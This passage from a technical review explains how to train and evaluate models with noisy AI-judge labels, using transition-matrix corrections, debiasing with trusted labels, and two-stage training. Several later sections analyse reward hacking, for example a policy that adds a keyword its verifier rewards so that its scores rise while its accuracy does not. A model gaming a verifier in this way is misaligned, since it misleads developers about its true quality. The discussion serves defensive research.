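The forward correction usually did better in practice, although the backward correction has the stronger theoretical guarantee. The backward correction's expected loss is correct for every prediction, while the forward correction only guarantees that the best model is the same as with clean labels. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, Patrini and colleagues mislabelled 60% of the images in five of the classes, for instance cats as dogs. A 32-layer network scored 53.6% without correction, 74.3% with the backward correction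 and 87.6% with the forward one, compared with 90.1% on clean labels. They suspected that the backward correction did worse because inverting the matrix caused numerical trouble or because the altered loss was harder to optimize.

### Estimating the matrix

That test used the true matrix, which developers don't normally know. Patrini and colleagues also tried estimating it without any trusted labels. For each class, they took the image that a network trained on the noisy labels most confidently placed there, and assumed that it belonged to that class. With this estimate, the forward correction's score fell to 77.6%. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 68.4% to 15.9%, slightly worse than the 17.1% without correction.

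A few trusted labels make this step much more reliable. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called the *gold loss correction*. In the physician's case, the developer would first train a network on the judge's grades to predict how likely the judge is to approve any answer. Averaging those predictions over the answers the physician marked right gives the first row of the matrix, and averaging them over the answers marked wrong gives the second. The developer would then train a new network on both sets of labels, using the forward correction for the judge's grades and the ordinary loss for the physician's.

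Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with trusted labels for 5% of the data and flipped labels among the rest. Averaged over all noise levels, the error rate was 36.9% for a model trained on the trusted labels alone, 49.2% for one trained on everything without correction, and 25.2% with the gold loss correction. These averages overstate the method's benefit because they include noise levels up to 100%, where every review has the opposite label. Such labels badly mislead an uncorrected model, but they are as informative as correct labels once the matrix is known.

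Another experiment is closer to using an AI judge, because the noisy labels came from a weak image classifier that was right only 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. With trusted labels for 1% of the images, the correction reduced the error rate from 28.3% to 26.9%. With trusted labels for 10%, it reduced the error rate from 25.9% to 19.2%. A simpler method, which trained a network on the trusted labels and blended its predictions with the noisy labels, did slightly better at 17.8%.

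### When J is close to zero

The backward correction divides by *J*. Take a judge with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, so that J = 0.1. The corrected losses become

A = 6ℓ₁ − 5ℓ₀
B = 5ℓ₀ − 4ℓ₁

A and B still average out correctly, but a single grade now changes the loss much more. The gap between them is (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)/J, seven times as large as for the judge with J = 0.7. Averaging away the extra noise takes roughly 50 (7²) times as many grades.

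More grades from the judge cannot fix errors in the matrix. If the physician finds 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, estimating J by simple counting gives a standard error of about 0.07 for the good judge and 0.10 for the weak one. For the weak judge, the standard error is as large as J, so the developer can't be confident that the judge is better than chance. If the estimate is negative, the correction will train the model to prefer wrong answers.

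When J = 0, the matrix has no inverse. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing it with the identity matrix (the matrix of a perfect judge) before inverting, which keeps the numbers from becoming too large by treating the labels as cleaner than they are. The forward correction avoids dividing by J, but it can't add information that the labels lack. For the weak judge, the predicted approval rate is 0.4 + 0.1q, which rises only from 40% to 50% as q goes from zero to one.

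### Learning weights or new labels instead

Other methods use trusted labels without estimating error rates. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, start from the idea that a noisy example is useful if training on it also improves the model's predictions on trusted examples. At each training step they compute a gradient for every noisy example in the batch, which gives the direction in which that example would change the model. They also compute the average gradient on the trusted examples. A small step of size α, with weight wᵢ on noisy example i, changes the trusted loss by approximately

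−α × Σ wᵢ (gᵢ · g_trusted)

The dot product of an example's gradient with the trusted gradient measures how much that example helps. The method sets negative dot products to zero and scales the rest to sum to one. If the trusted gradient is (2, 1) and three noisy examples have gradients (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5), the dot products are 3, 1 and −1.5, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

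With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random and 1,000 trusted images, learned example weights scored 86.9%. Random weights, followed by a little training on the trusted images, scored 86.6%. Most of the benefit in that test evidently came from varying the weights during training, which keeps a network from memorizing its labels. Learned weights look more valuable when the errors are biased toward one class. When Ren and colleagues relabeled 40% of the images as a single "background" class, learned weights scored 86.7% with ten trusted images per class, while random weights without the extra training scored 69.5%.

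When the judge has probably rejected a right answer, changing the rejection to an approval would be better than ignoring it, which is all reweighting can do. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) does this with a second network that takes an example and its noisy label and produces a new label, expressed as probabilities. The main model trains on the new labels for a few steps. The second network then changes its labels in ways that would have lowered the main model's loss on trusted examples. Because the second network sees the example as well as the label, it can learn that the judge is unreliable on, say, long answers.

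How much each approach helps depends heavily on whether the errors are artificial:

| Method | CIFAR-10, artificial errors | Clothing1M, real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (a later version) | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Gold loss correction | 86.6% | 73.7% |
| Learned labels | 86.8% | 75.8% |

Gold loss correction assumes that label errors depend only on the true class. It beat learned weights by more than 20 points on artificial errors that fit this assumption, but it had no lead on the real errors in Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photos with labels derived from users' tags.

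Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, found that relabelling helped greatly when the noisy labels came from hand-written rules. On a task that sorts questions into six types, ordinary training on the rules' labels scored 66.8%, the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues 83.4%, and their relabelling method 94.8%. Training on trusted labels for the whole dataset scored 96.7%. But the relabelling method used 500 trusted examples, more than 80 per type, and the paper did not compare it with training directly on those 500. The same group later showed in *Weaker Than You Think* that this baseline is hard to beat.

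### Flipped preferences

In the preference pairs that train reward models, a noisy label is a *flip*, where the annotator or judge prefers the worse answer. If every pair has the same chance η of a flip, both error rates equal η and J = 1 − 2η. Let ℓ be the ordinary loss for the recorded preference and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite one. The backward correction becomes

((1 − η)ℓ − ηℓ′) / (1 − 2η)

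This loss is known as rDPO, after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A more cautious version, cDPO, uses (1 − η)ℓ + ηℓ′. With η = 0.2, it trains the model to be 80% confident in each recorded preference instead of certain.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, compared both losses on reward models built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, after flipping some of the training pairs at random. They also tested their own filtering method. These are average accuracies over several test sets:

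| Pairs flipped | No correction | cDPO | rDPO | Filtering by two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

Both corrections helped when 20% of the labels were flipped at random and hurt at 40%, even though they are designed for random flips. At η = 0.4, J is only 0.2 and the rDPO loss is 3ℓ − 2ℓ′, so instability may be part of the reason. The true error rate was probably also higher than 40%, because the original preferences contained mistakes. If a fifth of them were already wrong, flipping 40% at random leaves 44% wrong and J falls to 0.12. But cDPO doesn't divide by J and did even worse, so dividing by a small J can't be the whole explanation.

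The filter trains two reward models. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose recorded preferences its scores support most strongly, and the other model trains on that selection. The models exchange selections because a model that chose its own training data would tend to reinforce its own mistakes. The method needs no trusted labels, but it does need a rough estimate of the noise rate to determine how many pairs to drop.

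More recent methods allow some examples to be noisier than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, and that AI judges sometimes favour long answers with factual errors. An automated check for suspicious labels flagged 6% of the AI labels in UltraFeedback and 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF. The paper's method matches labelled examples to the model's predictions on similar text and leaves out the fraction that fits worst. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree.

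These filters can remove isolated mistakes, but they are likely to keep a shared bias. If a judge consistently prefers longer answers, similar examples will carry similar wrong labels, and a correct label will look like an outlier. The filters rely on consistency rather than on trusted labels, which could reveal the bias.

### Corrected rewards for noisy verifiers

For a reward of 0 or 1, the backward correction is simple:

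corrected reward = (noisy reward − FP) / J

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 for an approval and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14 for a rejection. The average reward is then 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong answers.

Using these corrected rewards in GRPO changes nothing, because GRPO's normalization cancels both the subtraction of FP and the division by J. The correction therefore has to come after the normalization. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri et al., 2025) shows that the corrected gradient is exactly unbiased for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. For ordinary GRPO, the gradient is only approximately unbiased, because the correct divisor is the standard deviation of error-free rewards, which has to be estimated. If the estimated variance is negative, the method replaces it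 with a small positive number.

When error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies each reward-driven update by 1/J. This is much like raising the learning rate or weakening any penalty for drifting from the starting model. It can recover training speed lost to random errors, but does not affect which answers in a group the policy learns to prefer.

The measured gains are modest. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from a set of labelled answers. One of those models rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, but the wrong answers were synthetic, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

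Cai and colleagues tested both a backward and a forward correction. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier model. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

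### Errors that depend on more than the true label

The matrix methods for judges and verifiers all assume one set of error rates for all right answers and another for all wrong ones. But Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter. A single average rate would correct too much on easy problems and far too little on hard ones. The same verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so a matrix measured at the start of training may be badly out of date by the end.

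The assumption can fail even when the average rates are correct. In experiments by a different Zhu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, the answer key contained wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. The forward correction failed even with the true noise rates, and re-verifying the labels was the only remedy that worked.

A uniform correction struggles when a wrong label matches the model's own mistake. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 40, the key gives 42, and the model often answers 42. The verifier rewards every 42 and rejects every 40. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so rescaling the rewards leaves 42 on top, and training reinforces the mistake each time the problem comes up. If the key instead gave a number the model never produces, every answer would score zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

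Exploitable errors could be even worse. The keyword verifier has the same matrix as this judge, but it gives a wrong answer with the keyword a reward of 1 and an ordinary right answer 0.8 on average. The backward correction raises these rewards to 1.29 and 1, increasing the keyword's advantage from 0.2 to 0.29, so it would probably speed up reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi, whose search covered work up to September 2026, found no test of either team's corrections against an exploitable false positive.

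## Measuring a judge's bias on trusted labels and subtracting it

Correcting a judge with a transition matrix requires a model of its errors, and the correction can fail when that model is wrong. A developer who only needs an average grade doesn't need such a model. If the physician and the judge grade the same 100 answers, the average difference between their grades estimates the judge's bias, whatever its cause. The developer can then subtract this estimate from the judge's average over the other million answers.

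### Estimating an average

Suppose the judge approves 45% of the million answers. Of the 100 answers that both have graded, the judge approves 46 and the physician marks 52 as right, so the judge is six points too harsh. The corrected estimate is 45 + 6 = 51%. If Y is the physician's grade (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and Ŷ is the judge's,

estimate = mean of Ŷ over the large set + mean of (Y − Ŷ) over the trusted set

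Statisticians call Y − Ŷ the *residual*. If the trusted answers are a random sample from the same pool, Ŷ has the same expected average in both sets, so the two Ŷ terms cancel and leave the expected value of Y. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, though a judge that flipped coins would make it noisier.

Survey statisticians have used this formula as the "difference estimator" since 1976. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied it to machine learning predictions and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and any other quantity that minimizes a convex loss. They noted the link to survey sampling, but Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, argues that later work has neglected the survey field's methods for choosing samples and checking for problems.

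### How many trusted labels a judge can save

With *n* trusted labels and *N* judge labels on separate answers, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − Ŷ)/n + Var(Ŷ)/N

With a million judge labels, the second term is negligible. Suppose half the answers are right and a better judge agrees with the physician 90% of the time, erring equally often in each direction. The residual is then 0 for 90% of answers, +1 for 5% and −1 for 5%, so its variance is 0.1. The physician's grades alone have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Combining 100 trusted labels with the judge's labels therefore gives the same precision as 250 trusted labels alone, and the standard error falls from 5 points to 3.2. A billion more judge labels would leave it at 3.2, so to reduce it further the developer needs more trusted labels or a judge that agrees with the physician more often.

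In this balanced case, a judge with less than 75% agreement does more harm than good. At 70%, the residual variance is 0.3, and 100 trusted labels do the work of only 83. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = mean of Y over the trusted set + λ × (mean of Ŷ over the large set − mean of Ŷ over the trusted set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge. When judge labels are unlimited, the best λ is Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ). For the judge with 90% agreement, this is 0.8, and 100 trusted labels combined with the judge give the same precision as 278 trusted labels alone. For the judge with 70% agreement, it is 0.4, and the equivalent number is 119. With the best λ, the estimate is never worse than one from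 the trusted labels alone. But developers have to estimate λ from the same few trusted labels, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) disputes that the guarantee still holds when they do.

The best λ multiplies the value of each trusted label by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that this correlation limits how many trusted labels any debiasing method can save. They also proved that the multiplier is at most two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In their experiments, larger multipliers appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is discouraging for alignment, because trusted labels are hardest to replace when the model in training is as capable as its judge.

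A judge's grades can agree with the physician's most of the time and still correlate poorly with them. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with the physician on 95% of answers but saves no trusted labels. Agreement is also a poor guide to bias. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge with 90% agreement can misestimate a model's score by ten points in either direction, so its uncorrected grades reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

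### Different biases in different groups

A single correction can also fail when a developer compares two models. The judge with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives scores a model with 20% accuracy at 24%, four points too high, and one with 80% accuracy at 66%, fourteen points too low. If the developer pools equal numbers of trusted labels from both, the average correction is +5 points, and the corrected scores are 29% and 71%. The difference is still 42 points instead of 60. Mozer shows that more trusted labels cannot reduce this kind of error, because the pooled correction cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The developer can fix this by measuring the judge's bias separately for each model.

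A developer can also use survey methods to choose which answers to send to the physician. Neyman allocation, from 1934, puts more labels where the residuals vary most. Suppose the judge disagrees with the physician on 36% of answers about drug interactions and 4% of the rest, with balanced errors and half the answers in each group. The residuals have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2, so the physician should grade three answers about drug interactions for each answer from the other group. With 100 labels, this lowers the standard error from 4.5 points to 4.0.

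Removing a bias that developers expect but haven't measured, such as a preference for length, can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this happens when length really does go with quality. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores, and removing its influence made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The same adjustment helped on LLMBar, where longer answers were not better. Developers need trusted labels to tell which of these cases applies.

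### Labels that only rule an answer out

Sometimes a developer knows the bias of a weak label in advance. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient, but can often rule out heart disease. In the paper's scheme, each question has *K* possible answers. The developer picks one at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a "not this answer" label.

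Let *q* be the share of "not this answer" questions on which the model avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. A right answer always avoids it, while a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the wrong options. Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options (K = 4) and q = 0.9, the model's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. It takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy of these labels, or about 3.9 here, to match the precision of one ordinary label.

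Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds of label by weighting the accuracy estimate from each by the inverse of its variance. At 70% accuracy, the estimate from 100 ordinary labels has a standard error of 4.6 points, the estimate from 1,000 "not this answer" labels has one of 2.8, and the combined estimate has one of 2.4. A second estimator finds the accuracy that makes both sets of labels most probable, and gives nearly the same result in large samples. Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to guide an automated search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

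All of this depends on the option being chosen at random. If specialists chose what to rule out, they might pick absurd options that the model would never choose. Then *q* would be 1 and the estimated accuracy would be 100%, however poor the model was.

### Subtracting the bias from a training loss

Subtracting one number from every answer's score does not change which answer scores best, so training needs a correction that varies between examples. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the residual correction to the DPO loss for preference pairs. Their method, Debiased DPO or DB-DPO, minimizes

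average DPO loss on the judge's pairs − average over the human-labelled pairs of w × (DPO loss with the judge's label − DPO loss with the human's label)

The second average estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the first. The weight *w* is needed because the two sets of answers may come from different models. It is a *density ratio*, the probability that the model behind the judge's pairs writes these two answers divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled pairs does. If the developer doesn't know these probabilities exactly, a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart can estimate the ratio.

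When the judge and the human agree on a pair, the two losses in the brackets are equal and the pair adds nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the difference between the losses is proportional to how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, relative to its starting point. The correction therefore pushes the model towards the human's choice with constant force, even after the model has learned it. A model that memorized enough of these pairs could drive the loss towards minus infinity. This cannot happen under the theory's assumption that rewards are bounded.

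Under that assumption and several others, Xia and colleagues bound how far the trained policy's reward can fall short of the ideal policy's. The bound has three terms. The first shrinks with more judge labels. The second shrinks with more trusted labels, and fewer of these are needed when the judge seldom disagrees with people. The third depends on errors in the estimated density ratio and on the judge's disagreement rate, so extra labels reduce it only if they improve that estimate.

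Their second method, DIPO, builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which directly maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answers to those of a reference model. At each step the policy writes new answers and the judge compares them with the reference model's. DIPO then subtracts the judge's bias. It estimates this bias from a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, weighting each pair by how likely the current policy is to write those answers. A variant, DIPO+, adds a term that uses only the human labels.

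In the experiments, 20% of the labels were trusted. The judges had built-in biases towards the first answer, longer answers or answers that the judge model itself found likely, and agreed with the trusted labels on only 63–67% of pairs. These are the win rates against a fixed set of comparison answers:

| Training method | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, simple mixture of labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
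| DB-DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO, trusted labels throughout | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| IPO, simple mixture of labels | 70.2% | 65.6% | 58.8% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| IPO, trusted labels throughout | 89.5% | 78.3% | 63.6% |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between training on a simple mixture of labels and training on fully trusted labels. DIPO+ did better, but its extra term halves the effective penalty for drifting from the reference model, which may explain some of its gain. Claude Haiku 5.5 both supplied the trusted labels for summaries and dialogue and judged those results. When a GPT model judged the summaries instead, DIPO did slightly worse than simple mixing (67.0% against 67.7%), while DB-DPO and DIPO+ still did better than simple mixing.

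The main comparison has a serious omission: it doesn't include a model trained on the trusted 20% alone. For an average with balanced errors, a judge with 63% agreement has a residual variance of 0.37, so at λ = 1 an estimate from 100 trusted labels plus the judge would be only as precise as one from 68 trusted labels alone. This calculation applies only roughly to training, but it leaves open whether the judge's labels helped at all or whether the correction mainly undid the damage from mixing them in.

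In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did include that baseline, for image generators. Their method, DeDPO, trains on the synthetic labels for every pair and adds a similar correction on the human-labelled ones. They show this is equivalent to changing the labels. Suppose the judge labels a pair 0, the human labels it 1, and a quarter of the pairs have human labels. DeDPO then trains on a label of 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4. If the judge's label is 1 and the human's is 0, DeDPO trains on a label of −3. In practice, half of each training batch had human labels, so the multiplier was 2 instead of 4.

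With 1,250 human-labelled pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset and 3,750 labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, which agreed with people 83% of the time, the two image models got these scores on PickScore, an automated measure of human preference:

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, simple mixture | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same, with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
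| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

In this test, the AI labels added little or nothing without the correction, but with it they helped about as much as the same number of extra human labels. On a second dataset, where the AI judge agreed with people 93% of the time, the gains over simple mixing were mostly too small to distinguish from noise. In a blind test, human raters preferred DeDPO's images to those from simple mixing 54.1% of the time, ignoring ties. They preferred images from the model trained with 5,000 human labels to DeDPO's by a similar margin.

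DeDPO helped least when the AI labels came from the model in training. Pham and colleagues attribute this to "double-dipping", or using the same trusted pairs to train the labeler and to measure its bias. A labeler trained on those pairs tends to reproduce their labels, so its residuals there are close to zero and the correction disappears, even if the labeler makes many mistakes elsewhere. Developers should keep the trusted labels that measure a judge's bias separate from any used to train it.

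### Choosing comparisons for a biased judge

A correction can also become outdated when a developer changes the mix of questions the judge sees. Suppose the judge favours long answers by ten points too much on coding questions and ten points too little in casual chat. In an even mixture these errors cancel, so a check on trusted labels shows no overall bias. If the developer then makes coding comparisons 80% of the training set because they seem more informative, the net bias is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

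Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take this into account when choosing comparisons for the judge. They model the judge's preference as the human preference plus a deviation, and estimate both together from judge labels and a separate set of human ones. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every comparison, the judge's choices can't show whether it rewards accuracy or length. In the simplest case, with one number to learn about human preferences and one about the deviation, the useful information is

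A − C²/D

where A is the apparent information about human preferences, D the information about the judge's deviation, and C the overlap between them. Their method, NAOD, favours comparisons with little overlap, and gives priority to the aspects of human preference that most affect the final policy.

Du and colleagues tested NAOD with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The shortfall relative to a reference policy was 29% smaller for NAOD's policies than for those from a design that ignored the overlap. NAOD barely improved predictions of human choices, which were 58.27% accurate, compared with 58.22% for randomly chosen comparisons. To learn how the judges deviate from human labels, NAOD also used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which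 the budgets did not count. In simulations with too little of this earlier data, NAOD did worse than the design that ignored the overlap.

### When the policy outgrows its trusted data

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers throughout training, but the trusted labels may all be for answers written before it began. Weighting each label by a density ratio can correct for small changes, but the ratio is a product over every word, so it can grow very quickly. If the current policy is 5% more likely than the old model to choose each word of a 200-word answer, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. When a few weights are this large, most of the trusted labels can have almost no effect on the estimate. Even if one of 100 labels has a weight of only 50 and the rest have weights of 0.5, the set is about as informative as four equally weighted labels.

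Xia and colleagues limit this problem in DIPO by clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, although their theory assumes unclipped weights. Clipping keeps the estimate stable, but it also keeps the measured bias close to what it was for the old answers. A wider range lowered win rates on summaries. DB-DPO scored 74.6% with estimated density ratios and 74.0% with every weight set to 1, a difference within the margin of error. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well reweighting would work for a policy that had changed a lot.

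Reweighting cannot correct for a new kind of answer if the trusted set contains no examples of it. Suppose the judge approves any answer with a certain keyword, half the policy's answers are wrong, and 1% of the wrong ones contain the keyword. A random sample of 100 trusted answers then has a 61% chance of including no wrong answers with the keyword. From such a sample, the developer finds that the judge is five points too harsh, which is about right at the time, and adds five points to its scores.

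Now suppose the policy learns to put the keyword in half its answers, while its true accuracy stays at 50%. The judge approves all the answers with the keyword and about 45% of the others, or 72.5% overall. The correction raises this to 77.5%, an apparent improvement of more than 27 points that is entirely reward hacking. DIPO has the same weakness, because it collects new judge labels at every step but keeps the same human ones. To detect the new bias, the developer needs trusted labels on answers from the current policy.

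## Noisy signals as a prior: noisy training first, trusted labels second

Subtracting a judge's bias requires enough trusted labels to measure it. A developer who has only a few can instead use the judge's grades as a prior, a starting belief whose influence shrinks as trusted labels accumulate. Collecting more grades from the judge does little to restore that influence.

### How many trusted labels a judge is worth

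Suppose a judge approves 800 of a model's 1,000 answers, for an estimated success rate of 80%. A physician grades 30 answers and marks 15 right. Pooling all the labels gives 815/1,030, or 79%, so the physician's labels move the estimate by about one point.

Alternatively, the developer can decide that the judge's estimate deserves as much weight as *m* trusted labels:

estimate = (m × judge's rate + trusted successes) / (m + number of trusted labels)

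With m = 20, the judge counts as 16 successes and 4 failures, and the estimate is (16 + 15)/(20 + 30) = 62%. If the physician keeps grading and half the answers keep turning out right, the two estimates develop very differently:

| Trusted labels | Pooled with 1,000 judge labels | Judge as a prior worth 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| 300 | 73.1% | 51.9% |
| 3,000 | 57.5% | 50.2% |

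Pooling uses the same formula with m = 1,000, so the pooled estimate also moves towards 50%. But the number of cheap grades now determines how much weight the judge's grades get. With a million of them, the estimate would still be 79.9% after 3,000 trusted labels.

The right value of *m* depends on how far off the judge usually is. An average of *m* trusted labels has a variance of about 0.25/m. If the judge's rate is typically wrong by τ, its squared error is τ², and the two are equally reliable when

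m = 0.25 / τ²

A judge that is typically 11 points off is therefore worth about 20 trusted labels, and one that is 5 points off is worth 100. Collecting a million grades from the first judge instead of 1,000 would add the equivalent of less than one trusted label.

The best evidence about τ comes from earlier tasks that both the same judge and trusted graders graded. The new trusted labels provide a check on that estimate of τ. Here they came out 30 points below the judge, while a typical bias of 11 points and a sampling error of 9 would produce a gap of about 14. If this gap were all the developer knew about the judge, the formula would make the judge worth only three labels, and the estimate would be 53%. One gap this large is weak evidence, but after several the developer should lower *m*.

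The value of a judge's labels in training is harder to calculate. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge relabelled 155,577 human comparisons of chatbot answers and agreed with the human label 68% of the time, so *J* is about 0.36. If the errors were random and the answers closely matched, each judge label would carry roughly *J*², or 13%, of the information in a human label, and the whole set would carry as much information as about 20,000 human labels. Any bias that the judge's labels share would lower that figure.

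*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), which adapted hate-speech classifiers to new datasets, shows the influence of a prior fading as human labels are added. With 200 human labels alone, the classifiers averaged an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.765. Adding confident pseudo-labels from a LLaMA model raised this to 0.865, while pseudo-labels from BERT, an older and smaller model, raised it to 0.807. With 2,000 human labels, the difference between the two sources fell from 0.058 to 0.013.

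### Starting weights as a prior

Nobody can write down a sensible prior for each of a language model's billions of weights. Instead, developers usually train the model on noisy labels first and then on trusted ones, so the second stage starts from the weights learned in the first.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) used this recipe for a reward model that scores music. It trained the model for 2,000 steps on pseudo-labelled pairs of clips, then on 6,647 human-labelled examples. The first stage used label smoothing, which sets the training target for each label below full certainty, to keep the model from becoming overconfident. The first stage doesn't need to teach the model to predict quality. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a reward model first learned to tell different policies' answers apart, without human labels, and then learned from human rankings which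 answers people prefer.

This procedure only approximates a Bayesian prior, as we can see by training a single number. Let it start at the judge's 80%, and let each step move it 1% of the way towards the trusted average of 50%. The share of the starting gap that survives is

(1 − learning rate)^steps

After 91 steps, 40% of the gap is left and the estimate is 62%, matching the result from the prior worth 20 labels. After 500 steps it is 50.2%, and the judge's influence is almost gone. If the developer had 300 trusted labels instead of 30, the prior would give 51.9%, but 91 steps would still give 62%. In training, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how much of the noise remains, whereas in a Bayesian calculation the amount of trusted evidence does. Making a fixed number of passes over the trusted data helps somewhat, because more labels then mean more steps.

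Large networks can fit a handful of trusted labels almost perfectly, after which the updates become tiny and many mistakes from the first stage may remain. The second stage can also erase something useful that the network learned from the judge, because the same weights handle many kinds of question. For example, training on trusted grades about drug doses may change how a model grades answers about surgery.

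Early stopping, which ends a stage when performance on held-out labels stops improving, is the usual way to control this. The first stage has to end before the model starts to copy the noisy labels' mistakes, and when that happens depends on what it learned in pretraining. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu and colleagues) tested versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only one or ten million words. Unlike the standard version, these fitted the noisy labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat the labeling rules at any point in training.

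Zhu and colleagues found that training on noisy labels and then on trusted ones matched or beat the more elaborate methods they tested. Its advantage over training on trusted labels alone shrank as the number of trusted labels grew, as expected if the noisy stage acts as a prior. With 50 trusted labels per class, or 500 sentences for named-entity recognition, the noisy stage added less than one point on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues also varied how often the trusted labels agreed with the noisy ones. Performance was best at around 50% agreement and dropped substantially above 70%. Trusted labels that agree with the noisy ones may even strengthen a bias the model has learned from the noisy labels.

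### Two kinds of label on one budget

Mallen and Belrose measured how two-stage training performs when a developer has to pay for both kinds of label. They set a notional price of $1 for a trusted label and $0.10 for a weak label, their term for a noisy one. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the student was Llama-3 8B, which is sixteen times as large. The tasks were yes/no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether an ending fits a story. The student trained first on weak labels and then on trusted labels for different examples, with early stopping in both stages. The held-out labels used for early stopping also counted towards the budget.

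Averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and buying only trusted labels worked best from $1,024 up. Mallen and Belrose explain this by diminishing returns. The first weak labels move the student in the right direction, but once there are enough of them for training to level off, additional money is better spent on trusted labels. A developer who can afford enough trusted labels for training to level off doesn't need weak ones.

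They also reported the best mixture at each budget for three of the tasks:

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Approximate weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

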